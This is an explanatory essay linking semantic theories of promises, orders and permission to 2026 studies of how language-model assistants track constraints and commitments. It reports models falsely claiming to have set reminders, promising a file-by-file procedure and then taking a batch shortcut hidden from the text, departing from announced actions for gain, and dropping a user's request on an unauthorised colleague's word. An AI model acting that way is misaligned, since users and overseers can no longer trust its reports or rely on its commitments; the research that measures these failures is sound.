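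Kruthof tested reminders by having models go over the brief again after turns 2 and 4, this time within the conversation. The "knows but violates" rate for Qwen3-235B fell from 55% to 36%, so that model may have been partly neglecting the brief. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved, from 99% to 87% according to the stricter judge. But Llama-3.3-70B stayed above 90%, Gemini Flash-Lite fell only from 76% to 72%, and Gemini Pro didn't change. For these three, the second reading is more plausible.

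None of these studies included models from the second half of 2026. GPT-5.4's steadiness under pressure suggests that newer models may do better, but their persistence over 50 turns remains untested. With a model like Llama-3.3-70B, repeating the constraints isn't enough, and the user has to check the proposal itself.

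## Promises: whether they can be kept, are remembered and are kept

Semanticists built the classic theories of the conversational record for assertions. Stalnaker's rule removes possible worlds, Kamp's structures are true or false, and commitment stores list propositions. Portner's To-Do List made room for instructions, which are demands one person makes of another, but people who promise something place the demand on themselves and owe the result to somebody else. A theory of the record can draw on the philosophy of speech acts, the grammar of Korean and research on software agents to describe promises.

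### What a promise adds to the record

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle set out the conditions for a sincere promise. The main ones are:

- The speaker says that they will do something in the future.
- The hearer would prefer them to do it, and the speaker believes this.
- It isn't obvious to both of them that the speaker would do it anyway.
- The speaker intends to do it.
- The speaker means the utterance to put them under an obligation to do it.

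The second condition separates promises from threats. "I'll put almonds in every dish" has the form of a promise, but a host whose guest has a nut allergy will hear it as a threat. A promise also presupposes that the speaker can do what they promise. Searle at first saw no need to list this condition separately, because people don't intend to do what they believe is impossible.

Intention is the hardest of these conditions to establish for a language model. But Searle counted insincere promises as promises, because a speaker who doesn't intend to do what they promise has still taken responsibility for intending to do it. "I'll keep every dish nut-free" can therefore be recorded as a promise whether or not the model has that intention.

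English speakers often use the same words to promise and to predict, but Korean has a verb ending reserved for promises. A speaker can turn the stem *sa-* ("buy") into *sa-la* ("Buy it!"), *sa-ma* ("I'll buy it", as a promise) or *sa-ca* ("Let's buy it"). The linguists Raffaella Zanuttini, Miok Pak and Paul Portner analyse all three as adding an action to a To-Do List. The imperative adds it to the addressee's list, the promissive to the speaker's own, and the exhortative ("let's") to both.

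An entry on such a list contains little besides an action. For example, *Machines Getting with the Program* (2019) converts the command "please don't tell my daddy" into the entry "not to tell the speaker's daddy". The entry doesn't record who is owed the action, which matters for a promise.

The relation C*xy*(*p*) includes that person, and research on software agents adds further parts. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows work by Munindar Singh and by Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti in treating a commitment as a list of six things, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. Suppose the assistant says, "I'll remind you tomorrow morning to take the soup out of the freezer."

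| Part | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The debtor, who has to act | The assistant |
| y | The creditor, to whom x owes the action | The user |
| φ | The condition that makes the action due | It is tomorrow morning |
| α | The action | Sending the reminder |
| δ | The time within which x has to act | Before noon |
| ρ | The release, which would cancel the commitment | "No need, I've taken it out" |

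The condition φ works like the "if" clause in the promise to mark an error in a draft. The debtor doesn't have to do anything until φ holds.

### An order and a promise with the same content

Suppose a user writes "Keep every dish nut-free". In another conversation, the user gives no such order, but the assistant says "I'll keep every dish nut-free". On the To-Do List theory, an order adds an action to the addressee's list and a promise adds one to the speaker's. Here both add the same action to the assistant's list, so the order and the promise should last equally well. Having both should also be no better than having one, because the ranking of worlds depends on which actions are on the list, not on how many times they were added.

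The other theories don't imply this. Condoravdi and Lauer place the order among the user's preferences. Under the six-part definition, the promise creates a debt, but an order presumably creates one only once the assistant accepts it. Neither theory predicts how large the difference in a model's behaviour should be.

No one seems to have directly tested the prediction. A direct test would need orders and promises with matched wording, and a control in which the user gives the order twice, since any second mention might help. Existing experiments mostly cover orders. In *StateWise* (2026), for example, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 89% of the constraints in force at the first turn of a conversation and 65% at the eighth, but no comparable figure exists for promises.

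The closest evidence on the other half comes from a side experiment in *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark tests whether a model brings up something the user mentioned earlier. For instance, a user in a taxi says that a cello is in the boot, talks about other things, and then says that they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello. In the main version, the assistant's earlier replies were scripted. When GPT-4o wrote its own reply to the message about the cello, it later gave the reminder more reliably. Zhang and colleagues compare this to how people remember words better when they have produced them.

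This suggests that a model's own words may influence it more than other text does, in which case a promise could outlast an order. But the model's replies may also have repeated the important details or offered a reminder where the script didn't. *StateWise* reports evidence against the first explanation. When the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to write out the current constraints before each answer, the share that it obeyed fell by 21 percentage points. The list it wrote matched the true one only 0.3% of the time.

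A model's earlier answers can also influence later ones when nobody asks for consistency. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found this effect with survey questions and removed it in all 22 models tested by deleting a single direction (one pattern in the activations) from each. Survey answers aren't promises, but the same intervention could show whether a model keeps a promise such as "I'll keep every dish nut-free" partly because the promise appears under the assistant's name.

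### Promises that nothing can carry out

A promise can fail in three ways. It may have been impossible to keep from the start. The speaker may not remember it when the time comes. Or the speaker may remember it and be able to keep it, but do something else.

The reminder about the soup often fails at the first point. A chat assistant runs when the user sends a message and then stops. Unless the surrounding software can start it again tomorrow morning, no reminder will come. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the assistant's tools or software could carry it out, and they distinguish three kinds of failure:

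- The assistant has no means of performing the action, as when it says "I'll email you the summary" and has no email tool.
- The action falls at a time when the assistant isn't running and can't schedule anything.
- The action belongs to somebody else, as in "A colleague will call you back", and the assistant has no way of passing on the request.

An assistant can keep a promise to review a file once the user has sent it, because the user's message starts the assistant again. It can keep the nut-free promise for the same reason.

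Even a promise that the assistant could keep may require it to act immediately. If it has a reminder tool and says "I'll remind you at 9 am" without calling the tool, the user will get no reminder. Tang and colleagues count this as a failure, along with replies like "Done! Reminder set" when no tool has set one. In the record, that reply is a false assertion rather than a promise, but it leaves the user with the same mistaken expectation.

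Models received 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" and "Have someone contact me about this charge". The table shows the average rate at which replies from four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in any of these ways. The models had no information about when they would run again.

| What the assistant had | Replies that failed |
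|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| A clock, a calculator and a document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler and reminders | 14.8% |
| The same, plus a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| The same, plus a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty promise and 8.7% claimed to have done something that never happened, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. This rate depends heavily on the mixture of requests. Just over half came from templates that the researchers wrote, because real chat logs contained almost no suitable requests. Across two versions of the assistant, a general one and a customer-support one, templated requests failed 52% of the time and real voice-assistant commands failed 26% of the time. Requests to remember something for next time failed most often, at 82%. The automatic checker was also somewhat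 too strict. If every reply that it might have wrongly flagged is counted as acceptable, the total failure rate falls to 31.5%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools. In 82%, it told the user that it couldn't do what they wanted or explained how they could arrange it themselves. It never falsely claimed to have acted. The comparison isn't entirely fair because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge and graded its own replies, but the gap is far too large for leniency to be a likely explanation. When it had a scheduler, it often asked a question such as what time the user wanted, and it failed to make the necessary tool call for only 1.2% of its promises.

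Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the smaller models. The first adds a few facts to the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second adds instructions, including one never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third checks each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail the check. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Refusals of requests it could have met, with a scheduler |
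|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting the promise works best, but it can't add a missing tool call. It changes "I'll remind you at 9" to a statement that there will be no reminder, so the user still has to set one.

The To-Do List theory helps explain why the facts reduce failures in one setting and not the other. The list ranks only worlds that are still open. If it is common ground that the assistant can't act between messages, it sends the reminder in none of those worlds, so adding the reminder to the list doesn't change their ranking. The promise is then as pointless as asserting something everyone already accepts. Once the assistant has a scheduler, it sends the reminder in some open worlds, so the promise makes sense again, but the assistant still has to make a tool call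 to keep it.

A user who doesn't know how the assistant runs will probably assume it can do what it promised, just as hearers accept that a stranger who mentions a vet has a dog, and may go to bed expecting a reminder. By the rules, the record correctly shows what the assistant promised. The fault lies in the assistant's abilities and in the model's information about them. Searle's conditions require speakers to be able to do what they promise, but neither the To-Do List nor the context set includes such a rule.

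### Remembering when the moment comes

If a promise can be kept, the assistant has to act on it at the right moment, often without being asked. Psychologists call this prospective memory. It differs from answering a question about the past because nothing prompts the person to search their memory. Tests of prospective memory in language models use things the user has mentioned or scheduled, not promises the model has made, so they test theories of promising only indirectly.

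In *TriggerBench*, Zhang and colleagues used the same conversations to test whether models could recall a detail when asked and whether they would raise it unprompted. GPT-4o answered direct questions, such as where the cello was, correctly at least 98% of the time, even when the conversation was 100,000 tokens long. When it had to raise the detail itself, its success rate fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest, a decline that direct questions alone would barely have revealed.

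They also compared mentioning something with asking for a reminder about it. In one version, the user only says where an object is. In the other, the user adds a request such as "If I seem to have forgotten about that, please give me a heads-up." The rest of the conversation is identical. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the reminder when the user had left or changed something that would matter later.

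| Conversation | User only mentions it | User asks for a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 57% | 100% |
| Short, with another request in the last message | 25% | 60% |
| 40,000 tokens | 31% | 81% |
| 40,000 tokens, with another request in the last message | 13% | 41% |

This fits the distinction between common ground and the To-Do List well. The statement about the cello only adds a fact, while the request also adds an action. The theory implies that the request should make a difference, although a helpful listener may volunteer a reminder even without one. The request clearly does make a difference, and the two versions differ in only one message.

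The lower rows are harder to reconcile with the theory. A longer conversation doesn't take the reminder off the list, and neither does a question about restaurants in the same message as "I've arrived", but both made GPT-4.1 less likely to give a reminder that the user had explicitly asked for. In another experiment, a reasoning model from the Qwen3 family worked on a competition mathematics problem before the reminder was due. The problem doesn't change what the assistant owes the user either, but the model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after short stretches of reasoning and about 40% of the time after the longest. After similar amounts of reasoning, it gave the reminder more often if it had solved the problem (47%) than if it had failed (38%).

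A model can also get a high score by reminding users of everything. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave 98% of the necessary reminders in short conversations. But Zhang and colleagues also tested cases where no reminder was necessary, for example because the taxi driver had already mentioned the cello. In those cases, GPT-5.2 stayed silent only 44% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o, which missed many more of the necessary reminders. When told to be extremely vigilant, GPT-4o gave necessary reminders 28 percentage points more often, but stayed silent in the other cases 35 points less often. In terms of the six-part definition, these models react to the moment without properly checking the condition φ. An unnecessary reminder is a small annoyance, but the same error would be worse if the promised action were a payment.

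If the entry were simply missing from the model's list, writing the list down should help. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this with a simulated week in 80 steps. At each step the model chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its pending tasks is due. Some tasks depend on the time ("Take asthma medication at 21:00") and others on events. The model sees the clock, the inbox and nine other sources of information only if it checks them. The menu also contains decoys.

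The score combines missed tasks with unnecessary actions:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + unnecessary + missed)

If a model does 60 of the 81 tasks at the right time, misses the other 21 and does 20 things that aren't due, it scores 120/161, or about 75%.

Eight models averaged 60.0% without help. When each kept its own list of pending tasks, cues and deadlines, the average rose to 62.8%, and unnecessary actions fell from 199 to 134 across all eight runs. Six models scored higher with a list, one of them only barely, and two scored lower. The list didn't help models remember tasks announced on an earlier day. They carried out 45% of these without it and 38% with it, but there were only seven such tasks, so the difference is four successes out of 56 attempts. Models did best, averaging 65.1%, when they could switch on a regular reminder to check their surroundings. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%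 with this option.

An explicit To-Do List helps a little, mainly by stopping models from doing things they shouldn't, but many failures had another cause. With a fixed nudge every 30 minutes, models carried out 60% of the tasks that required looking at the clock, but only 16% of those that required checking something else, such as messages. An assistant that promises to book an appointment when a slot opens may record the promise perfectly and still not keep it because it never looks at the booking page. More checking isn't enough either. A team of agents checked its surroundings 1,661 times, compared with 106 for the single models, yet carried out only 5% of the tasks that required checking something other than the clock.

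The fault at this point is therefore partly in the record and partly outside it. In the conversation about the cello, the model can restate the fact, but the required action doesn't affect its reply, much as when a model repeats a constraint while breaking it. In the simulated week, the model often doesn't find out that the condition holds. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) uses separate steps for forming an intention, revising it and deciding to act. This design could separate the two causes, because each error belongs to one step.

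Even a model that remembers a promise at the right moment may no longer have permission to act on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that keep running between conversations, points out that an action someone authorised last week may not be allowed today. The few existing benchmarks in this area test whether the model recalls the task, but not whether it still has permission to do it.

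### Promising a method and taking a shortcut

A model that breaks a promise almost immediately after making it is less likely to have forgotten it. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant replies "Yes, I will read each file individually" and then processes all fifty with a single command. The shortcut appears in the log of its tool calls but not in its text.

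Shin subtracts the rate at which models follow the procedure from the rate at which they say they will. Under the default wording, roughly "check these files", Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and followed the procedure in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. The other five models did no better, and no model read any file individually. The results depended heavily on the wording of the request, and the table shows the percentage of files that each model read individually under three other wordings.

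| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 |

Four of the six models mostly or always did the job properly when the user explicitly ruled out the shortcut. For Claude Sonnet 4, a clear order therefore worked where a promise hadn't. The versions differ in wording as well as in who committed to what, so this doesn't show that orders last better than promises. The default wording may also have made the method seem optional.

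These models were able to keep the promise. When Shin took away the tool for processing files together, the average rose from 0% to 75%, and two of the three models with separately reported results went from 0% to 100%. A single correction from the user also repaired the behaviour in all 30 sessions under the default wording. Distance can't explain the failures, because there was no long conversation between the promise and the action. The remaining explanation is how much weight the models gave to the promise.

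Shin blames training that rewards models for what they write. If the reward depends only on the text, two models that write the same text get the same reward even if only one of them reads every file, so training gives no advantage to the model that keeps its word. Shin's first theorem concludes that a positive gap is inevitable, but that also requires the empirical premise that training favours shortcuts. Shin acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover training that rewards the actions themselves.

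The results for other tasks partly support the explanation. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, which makes an answer look better. They masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, although that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. But saving effort can't fully explain the results, because mentioning a deadline, which gives a model a reason to hurry, made all six models more careful.

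According to a second theorem, nobody can detect the gap from the text alone. The theorem covers only the part of a model's behaviour that the text doesn't predict, so it is true almost by definition. The experiment with human raters is more informative. Nine people read the models' replies without seeing the logs, and the majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. A user who wants to know whether an assistant has kept a promise about its method has to look at what the assistant did.

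The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The semantic theories describe the breach correctly, since the promise is on record and the log shows that it was broken, but they don't explain why it happened because they leave out what a speaker gains by keeping or breaking a promise.

### Breaking a promise for gain

Economic games make explicit what a player gains by breaking a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six games with three to five players. In each game, the players announce what they will do and then choose in private. In one game, each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players then share it equally.

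Suppose three players have each announced that they will contribute all five of their tokens. If they do, the pool of 15 becomes 22.5 and each gets 7.5. If one contributes nothing, the pool of 10 becomes 15 and each gets 5. The player who broke the promise also keeps their original 5 tokens and ends up with 10, while the others get 5 instead of 7.5. In a different game, players choose whether to go to a bar that is fun only when less than half the group goes. There, a player who said they would stay at home can sometimes go without hurting anyone.

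Across all the games, the models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of cases. They did so 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

It is unclear how many of these were broken promises. The models hadn't written the announcements. The prompt contained the words "You publicly announced", followed by an action. That may be enough to commit the model if commitments belong to the participant in the conversation. But Shi and colleagues used every possible announcement, including ones that nobody would welcome, such as ordering the expensive dish when the group is splitting the bill. By Searle's second condition, that isn't a promise, because the others would prefer the player not to do it. A player who then orders the cheap dish therefore hasn't broken a promise.

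The 56.6% should also be compared with the rate for a player who ignores their own announcement. Three of the games have two options and three have six. If every announcement is equally common, this player will depart from it half the time in the first three games and five sixths of the time in the others, which averages 66.7% with equal weight for each game. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% with three, four and five players. Most of the other models were between 54% and 68%, and only Qwen3-30B, at 29%, was far below. The results therefore look more like a tendency to pay little attention to promises than a habit of breaking them.

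The models' written reasoning suggests the same. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 departures from an announcement. For most models, most of this reasoning either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have considered the announcement without mentioning it.

The announcement was in the prompt immediately before the decision, so the models can't have lost it. But the same prompt also gave them the goal of maximising their payout. In the token game, "contribute five" and "maximise your payout" are both on the model's To-Do List, and no choice satisfies both. As with the ban on nuts and the budget, the theory doesn't rank one above the other, so it gives no reason to prefer the promise. Someone who thinks the model should have kept the promise is relying on a moral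 rule that promises outweigh profits, which isn't part of the semantics.

Two changes to the prompt would help to show whether a model breaks a promise through inattention or because it has a motive. One is to remove the announcement. If the model still chooses the same action, the announcement had no influence. The other is to remove the user's instruction to maximise its payout. If the model then keeps its promises, it had been breaking them to follow that instruction.

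## Withdrawing a constraint and releasing a promise

When a model has promised to do something, the creditor (the person to whom it owes the action) can release it from the promise, and the model then doesn't break the promise by not acting. Similarly, a user can withdraw a constraint, as the user in the dinner conversation does by dropping the budget. Both changes are hard to describe in the simplest theory of the record, where each update only removes possibilities.

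### Why a set of menus can't restore the right ones

Suppose the record contains only the set of menus the assistant may suggest. "No nuts" removes the menus with nuts, and "under 100 euros" removes those that cost 100 euros or more. If the user then withdraws the budget limit, the nut-free menus it removed should return. The theory needs another rule to restore them, because these updates can only remove menus.

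Both the budget and the ban on nuts excluded a 140-euro menu with almond cake. "You can spend more than 100 euros" should not restore that menu, because the ban on nuts is still in force. The obvious rule, which restores every menu that fits the new permission, would restore it along with all the other expensive menus.

No rule that uses only the set can solve this problem. Suppose that in another conversation the user sets the same budget but says, "If we stay under 100 euros, leave out nuts, because cheap ones are stale." While the budget holds, this request allows exactly the same menus as the general ban. Once the user drops the budget, it also allows menus with nuts that cost 100 euros or more, which the general ban still excludes.

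| Menu | Allowed before the user drops the budget | Allowed if every expensive menu comes back | Should be allowed after a ban on all nuts | Should be allowed after a ban on cheap nuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit salad, 90 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lobster, 140 euros | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Almond cake, 90 euros | No | No | No | No |
| Almond cake, 140 euros | No | Yes | No | Yes |

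The set of allowed menus doesn't show which instruction removed which menu. A rule that uses only this set and the new permission has the same input in both conversations, so its output is the same in both and wrong in at least one.

### Lewis on permission

In *A problem about permission*, Lewis (1975) studies the difficulty through a game in which a Master controls what a Slave does. The Slave tries to keep the actual world within a set of permissible worlds. A command removes the worlds where the Slave disobeys it, and a permission adds some, but not all, of the worlds where the Slave does what it permits. Suppose the Slave has orders to carry rocks every day and never to drink the Master's wine. On Thursday, the Master says that the Slave needn't work on Friday. This permits the Slave to take Friday off, but presumably not to take Saturday off too or to drink the Master's wine.

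Lewis considers several ways to choose the new worlds and finds none satisfactory:

- Adding as few worlds as possible would add only one, which would leave the Slave a single way to spend the holiday.
- Adding the worlds most similar to the permissible ones might force the Slave to spend Friday lifting weights, since that resembles carrying rocks.
- Adding the worlds that were closest to being permissible requires a ranking of forbidden worlds, and then a rule for how each permission changes the ranking.
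- Adding the worlds that best serve the Master's purposes assumes that the Slave knows those purposes, in which case the commands would hardly be necessary.

Another option is to list the requirements and strike out any that conflict with the permission. If the list has one entry for each day, this removes Friday's entry and leaves Saturday's. But the same set of worlds also fits a list with two entries, one requiring rocks to be carried every morning and the other every afternoon. Both entries conflict with a free Friday, and striking them out would free Saturday too. In "Scorekeeping in a Language Game", Lewis returned to the subject and proposed that permissibility changes so as to make the Master's words true, but conceded that this doesn't determine what the change is.

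Cancelling a whole command is much easier. The Master can remove it from a list of past commands, and the Slave then acts as if the Master had never given it. Lewis's difficulty comes from permissions that partly undo several commands. For example, a user who says, "You can add the bakery's pistachio cake, whatever it costs," makes an exception to both the ban on nuts and the budget but cancels neither.

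Some cases may have no correct answer. In an example Lewis takes from Thomas Cornides, someone may play only if they do their homework, and may watch television only if they play. They then get permission to watch television without doing their homework. It is unclear whether they may watch television without playing, and Lewis suspects that even knowing everything about the people involved might not settle the question.

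*A Problem about Permission and Possibility* (Yablo 2011) proposes that a forbidden world stays forbidden if something is wrong with it that could also be wrong with a world where the Slave obeyed the cancelled command. The 140-euro menu with almond cake stays forbidden because it contains nuts, and a menu within the budget could contain nuts too. The only thing wrong with the lobster menu was its price, so it becomes permissible. This is the right result for the general ban on nuts. For the ban on nuts in cheap menus, the record would also have to show that the user never objected to nuts in an expensive menu.

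Yablo also argues that a permission should cancel earlier commands so that they have no further influence. The weight-lifting holiday fails this test because the order to carry rocks still affects how the Slave spends Friday.

The same problem arises with facts. In Yablo's example, a teacher predicts a dry week and then says it might rain on Friday after all. The students should still expect the other six days to be dry. In Veltman's system, the "might" sentence would fail its test and leave no worlds.

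### What the record needs

The record of the dinner conversation needs a separate entry for each constraint, so that dropping the budget limit doesn't affect the ban on nuts. Portner's To-Do List has separate entries, and deleting one changes the ranking of menus correctly.

Each entry also needs a status, because the words "under 100 euros" stay in the transcript, and a model that searches it for constraints will find them. If the record marks the budget as withdrawn, the model can ignore it when choosing dishes but still state what it was, or restore it if the user asks.

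Finally, the record needs a rule about who may change a status. The assistant can't cancel its own promise to state the total cost, because it owes this to the user. This rule can be written with the relation C*xy*(*p*), which specifies the creditor, but not with a To-Do List alone.

In the simple case where a user cancels a whole constraint, these requirements predict that the model will behave as if the user had never given it. It may still act in ways that fit the old constraint, such as suggesting a menu for 90 euros after the user drops the budget. Relapse, which is acting on a constraint after its withdrawal, can therefore be detected only in behaviour that would be rare if the user had never given the constraint.

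### Acting on withdrawn constraints

Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, measured behaviour that would hardly ever occur by chance. The user asks for a Python program and then, in separate messages, for extra functions with particular names, such as "audit_log", which can be empty. The user then cancels one of these functions by name, and a program checks whether the model's code still defines it. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B still defined the cancelled function.

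| Extra functions requested | Cancelled immediately | Cancelled after unrelated messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Zhu calls this revocation inertia. It contradicts the prediction, because the number of other constraints shouldn't affect whether a cancelled one still applies. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 programs each.

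Further messages after the cancellation made no detectable difference. The relapse rate was already 23% immediately after the cancellation, so Qwen3-8B doesn't seem to have gradually lost track of it. Some of its code even came with a comment or closing remark saying that it had removed the function.

The user said both that the requirement was cancelled and that the model should no longer define the function, so a program that defines the function also breaks a new prohibition. In a purer test, the user would say only that the function is no longer required.

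Zhu's system, ReBIND, keeps a ledger of constraints outside the model. It marks each cancelled constraint with a "tombstone", which preserves the entry but removes the obligation. Before the model answers, ReBIND replaces the conversation with a single message that lists only the constraints in force. Relapse then fell to 0 out of 2,968 programs. The cancelled constraint was no longer in the model's input, so this result shows that the model can follow a correct list, but not that it can work one out. One drawback of the rewriting was that 7–11% of the answers contained code that the checker couldn't parse.

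A reminder takes less effort. When Zhu added one sentence saying that the user had revoked the requirement, relapse fell from 13.5% to 8.7%, whereas with an irrelevant sentence of similar length it was 14.0%. The evidence for the reminder's effect is borderline on the most cautious test. A reminder that also said not to define unnecessary functions reduced relapse to 4.7%.

The stronger models' perfect scores may not carry over to other tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on changes that the user considers and then rejects, using 414 tasks in programming, databases, mathematics and tool use. In one task, the user is buying four bags, considers buying two instead, and decides against it, so the total should still be 300 dollars. In terms of the Table, the user puts a proposal on it and takes it off again without changing what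 the user and the model have agreed.

| What happens in the conversation | Correct, one message | Correct, several messages |
|---|---|---|
| The user only gives the task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| The user also clarifies a requirement | Not tested | 51.0% |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Over several messages, a rejected change lowered accuracy by 8 points, but a clarification from the user also lowered it by about half as much. The single-message results are clearer evidence, because there the rejected change alone lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The new errors often contained the rejected content. The effect varied among newer models. On mathematics over several messages, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 77% to 62% after a rejected change, while Claude Sonnet 5's stayed at 65%.

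### Stating the record correctly and still relapsing

The record in *StateWise* has separate entries and a status for each. It consists of a set A of active constraints and a set R of withdrawn ones. Suppose a user asks for a summary in bullet points with at most 100 words, then lowers the limit to 80, and then drops the bullet points:

1. After the request, A contains the bullet points and the 100-word limit, and R is empty.
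2. After the amendment, A contains the bullet points and the 80-word limit, and R contains the old limit.
3. After the withdrawal, A contains only the 80-word limit, and R contains the old limit and the bullet points.

If the user asks for bullet points again, they move back to A. Changing the subject moves nothing.

The paper measures relapse as the share of constraints in R that a reply still satisfies. It leaves out constraints that replies usually satisfy anyway, such as a ban on the word "very", and amended constraints whose new version implies the old, since a 70-word summary satisfies both word limits. Llama-3.1-8B satisfied the remaining constraints less than 5% of the time when nobody had asked for them, but 11–13% of the time after a user had set and withdrawn them, so the withdrawn constraints still had some influence. As in Zhu's tests, the relapse rate didn't rise as the conversation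 went on, although the model's persistence with active constraints fell.

Asking the untrained model to write out the constraints had made its replies worse, so the paper trained it to write them out. The model learned first from correct examples, then from only those of its own outputs that stated the record correctly, satisfied every active constraint and didn't relapse. The last stage was preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable. In most pairs, the worse reply followed a withdrawn constraint.

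| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct record, familiar constraints | Relapse, familiar constraints | Correct record, new types included | Relapse, new types included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Not applicable | 11.0% | Not applicable | 13.0% |
| Trained on examples and its own outputs | 92% | 25.8% | 51% | 24.6% |
| With preference training as well | 89% | 4.2% | 50% | 9.4% |

With familiar constraints, the trained model stated the record correctly on 92% of turns, including which constraints the user had withdrawn, but it relapsed more than twice as often as before. Preference training sharply reduced relapse without making the record more accurate, so the improvement must have come from how the model used the record.

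Training a model to obey constraints may also make it more likely to follow constraints that users have withdrawn. When the preference pairs covered only active constraints, persistence rose, but so did relapse, from 24.6% to 28.4%. The earlier training had removed outputs with relapse but never showed the model that relapse was wrong.

The increase after the first stages may be specific to Llama. In Qwen2.5-7B, relapse stayed about the same after those stages (23.0% and 22.0%) and fell to 14.4% after preference training. The full training also lowered Llama's accuracy on a general instruction-following test by 6.5 points.

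### Who may release a promise

The user who sets a constraint in a private chat can also withdraw it, but in a group chat, someone may try to cancel a promise that the assistant made to somebody else. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in a company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the shared assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later, someone cancels the request. After some unrelated messages, the chat shows an automatic notice that the agenda is final.

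The researchers varied who cancelled the request, how they worded the cancellation, and how long the assistant had to wait, which gave 1,440 episodes. They used 360 to adjust the prompts and the scoring, and tested six models on the other 1,080. In half of the episodes, the assistant's instructions included a policy on who may cancel a request.

Their rule is that only the creditor can release a promise, or someone whom the creditor or the company's policy has authorised. They call this authority standing. It belongs to a person in relation to a particular promise, so a colleague may have it for one promise and lack it for the next. The rule distinguishes several messages that all seem to cancel the booking:

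- If Alice says "don't book it", or someone she has named to decide says so, the promise lapses.
- If another colleague says so, the promise stands.
- If a colleague reports that Alice no longer needs the room, this is only evidence that she may have released the assistant, so the assistant should ask her.
- If a colleague says that the room is closed, they need no authority, but the assistant should check.

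Outranking Alice doesn't by itself give a manager standing. People could reasonably disagree about this when there is no company policy, so Wei and colleagues excluded a manager's cancellations from most scores in those episodes.

The table shows the two main errors as percentages of runs. Where two figures appear, the first is without the policy and the second with it.

| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody had cancelled | Acted after the creditor's own cancellation | Dropped the promise, without asking, after someone without standing cancelled |
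|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 / 6 | 69 / 75 | 18 / 13 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 / 6 | 39 / 47 | 19 / 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 / 67 | 39 / 22 | 61 / 56 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 / 28 | 8 / 36 | 58 / 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 / 25 | 0 / 0 | 64 / 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 |

Qwen3.5-9B often told Alice it wouldn't book the room and then booked it a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but without a policy it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague of Alice's rank directly told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%.

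The models would have dropped some of these promises even if nobody had cancelled them. Llama-3.1-8B dropped promises about as often without a cancellation, so its 61% isn't evidence that it obeys colleagues. GPT-6.1 Sol's baseline of 17% came entirely from requests to post an announcement whose text was missing. It reasonably asked for the text, but the simulated colleague never supplied it.

GPT-6.1 Sol checked with Alice more often when the message was less direct. It did so in 92% of runs after a colleague hinted that nobody would need the room, and in 89% after a colleague reported that Alice had cancelled. But it never did so when the manager reported that she had cancelled. So rank affected its behaviour, although rank has no role in the creditor rule.

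A colleague can also try to undo Alice's cancellation by saying "go ahead with it after all". This should have no effect, because only Alice can release or restore the promise. Without the policy, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67–100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol usually refused, acting on it in only 8%. The policy reduced this rate to 11% for Qwen3.8-27B but left it near 90% for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma.

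### Whose promise it is and whether it still stands

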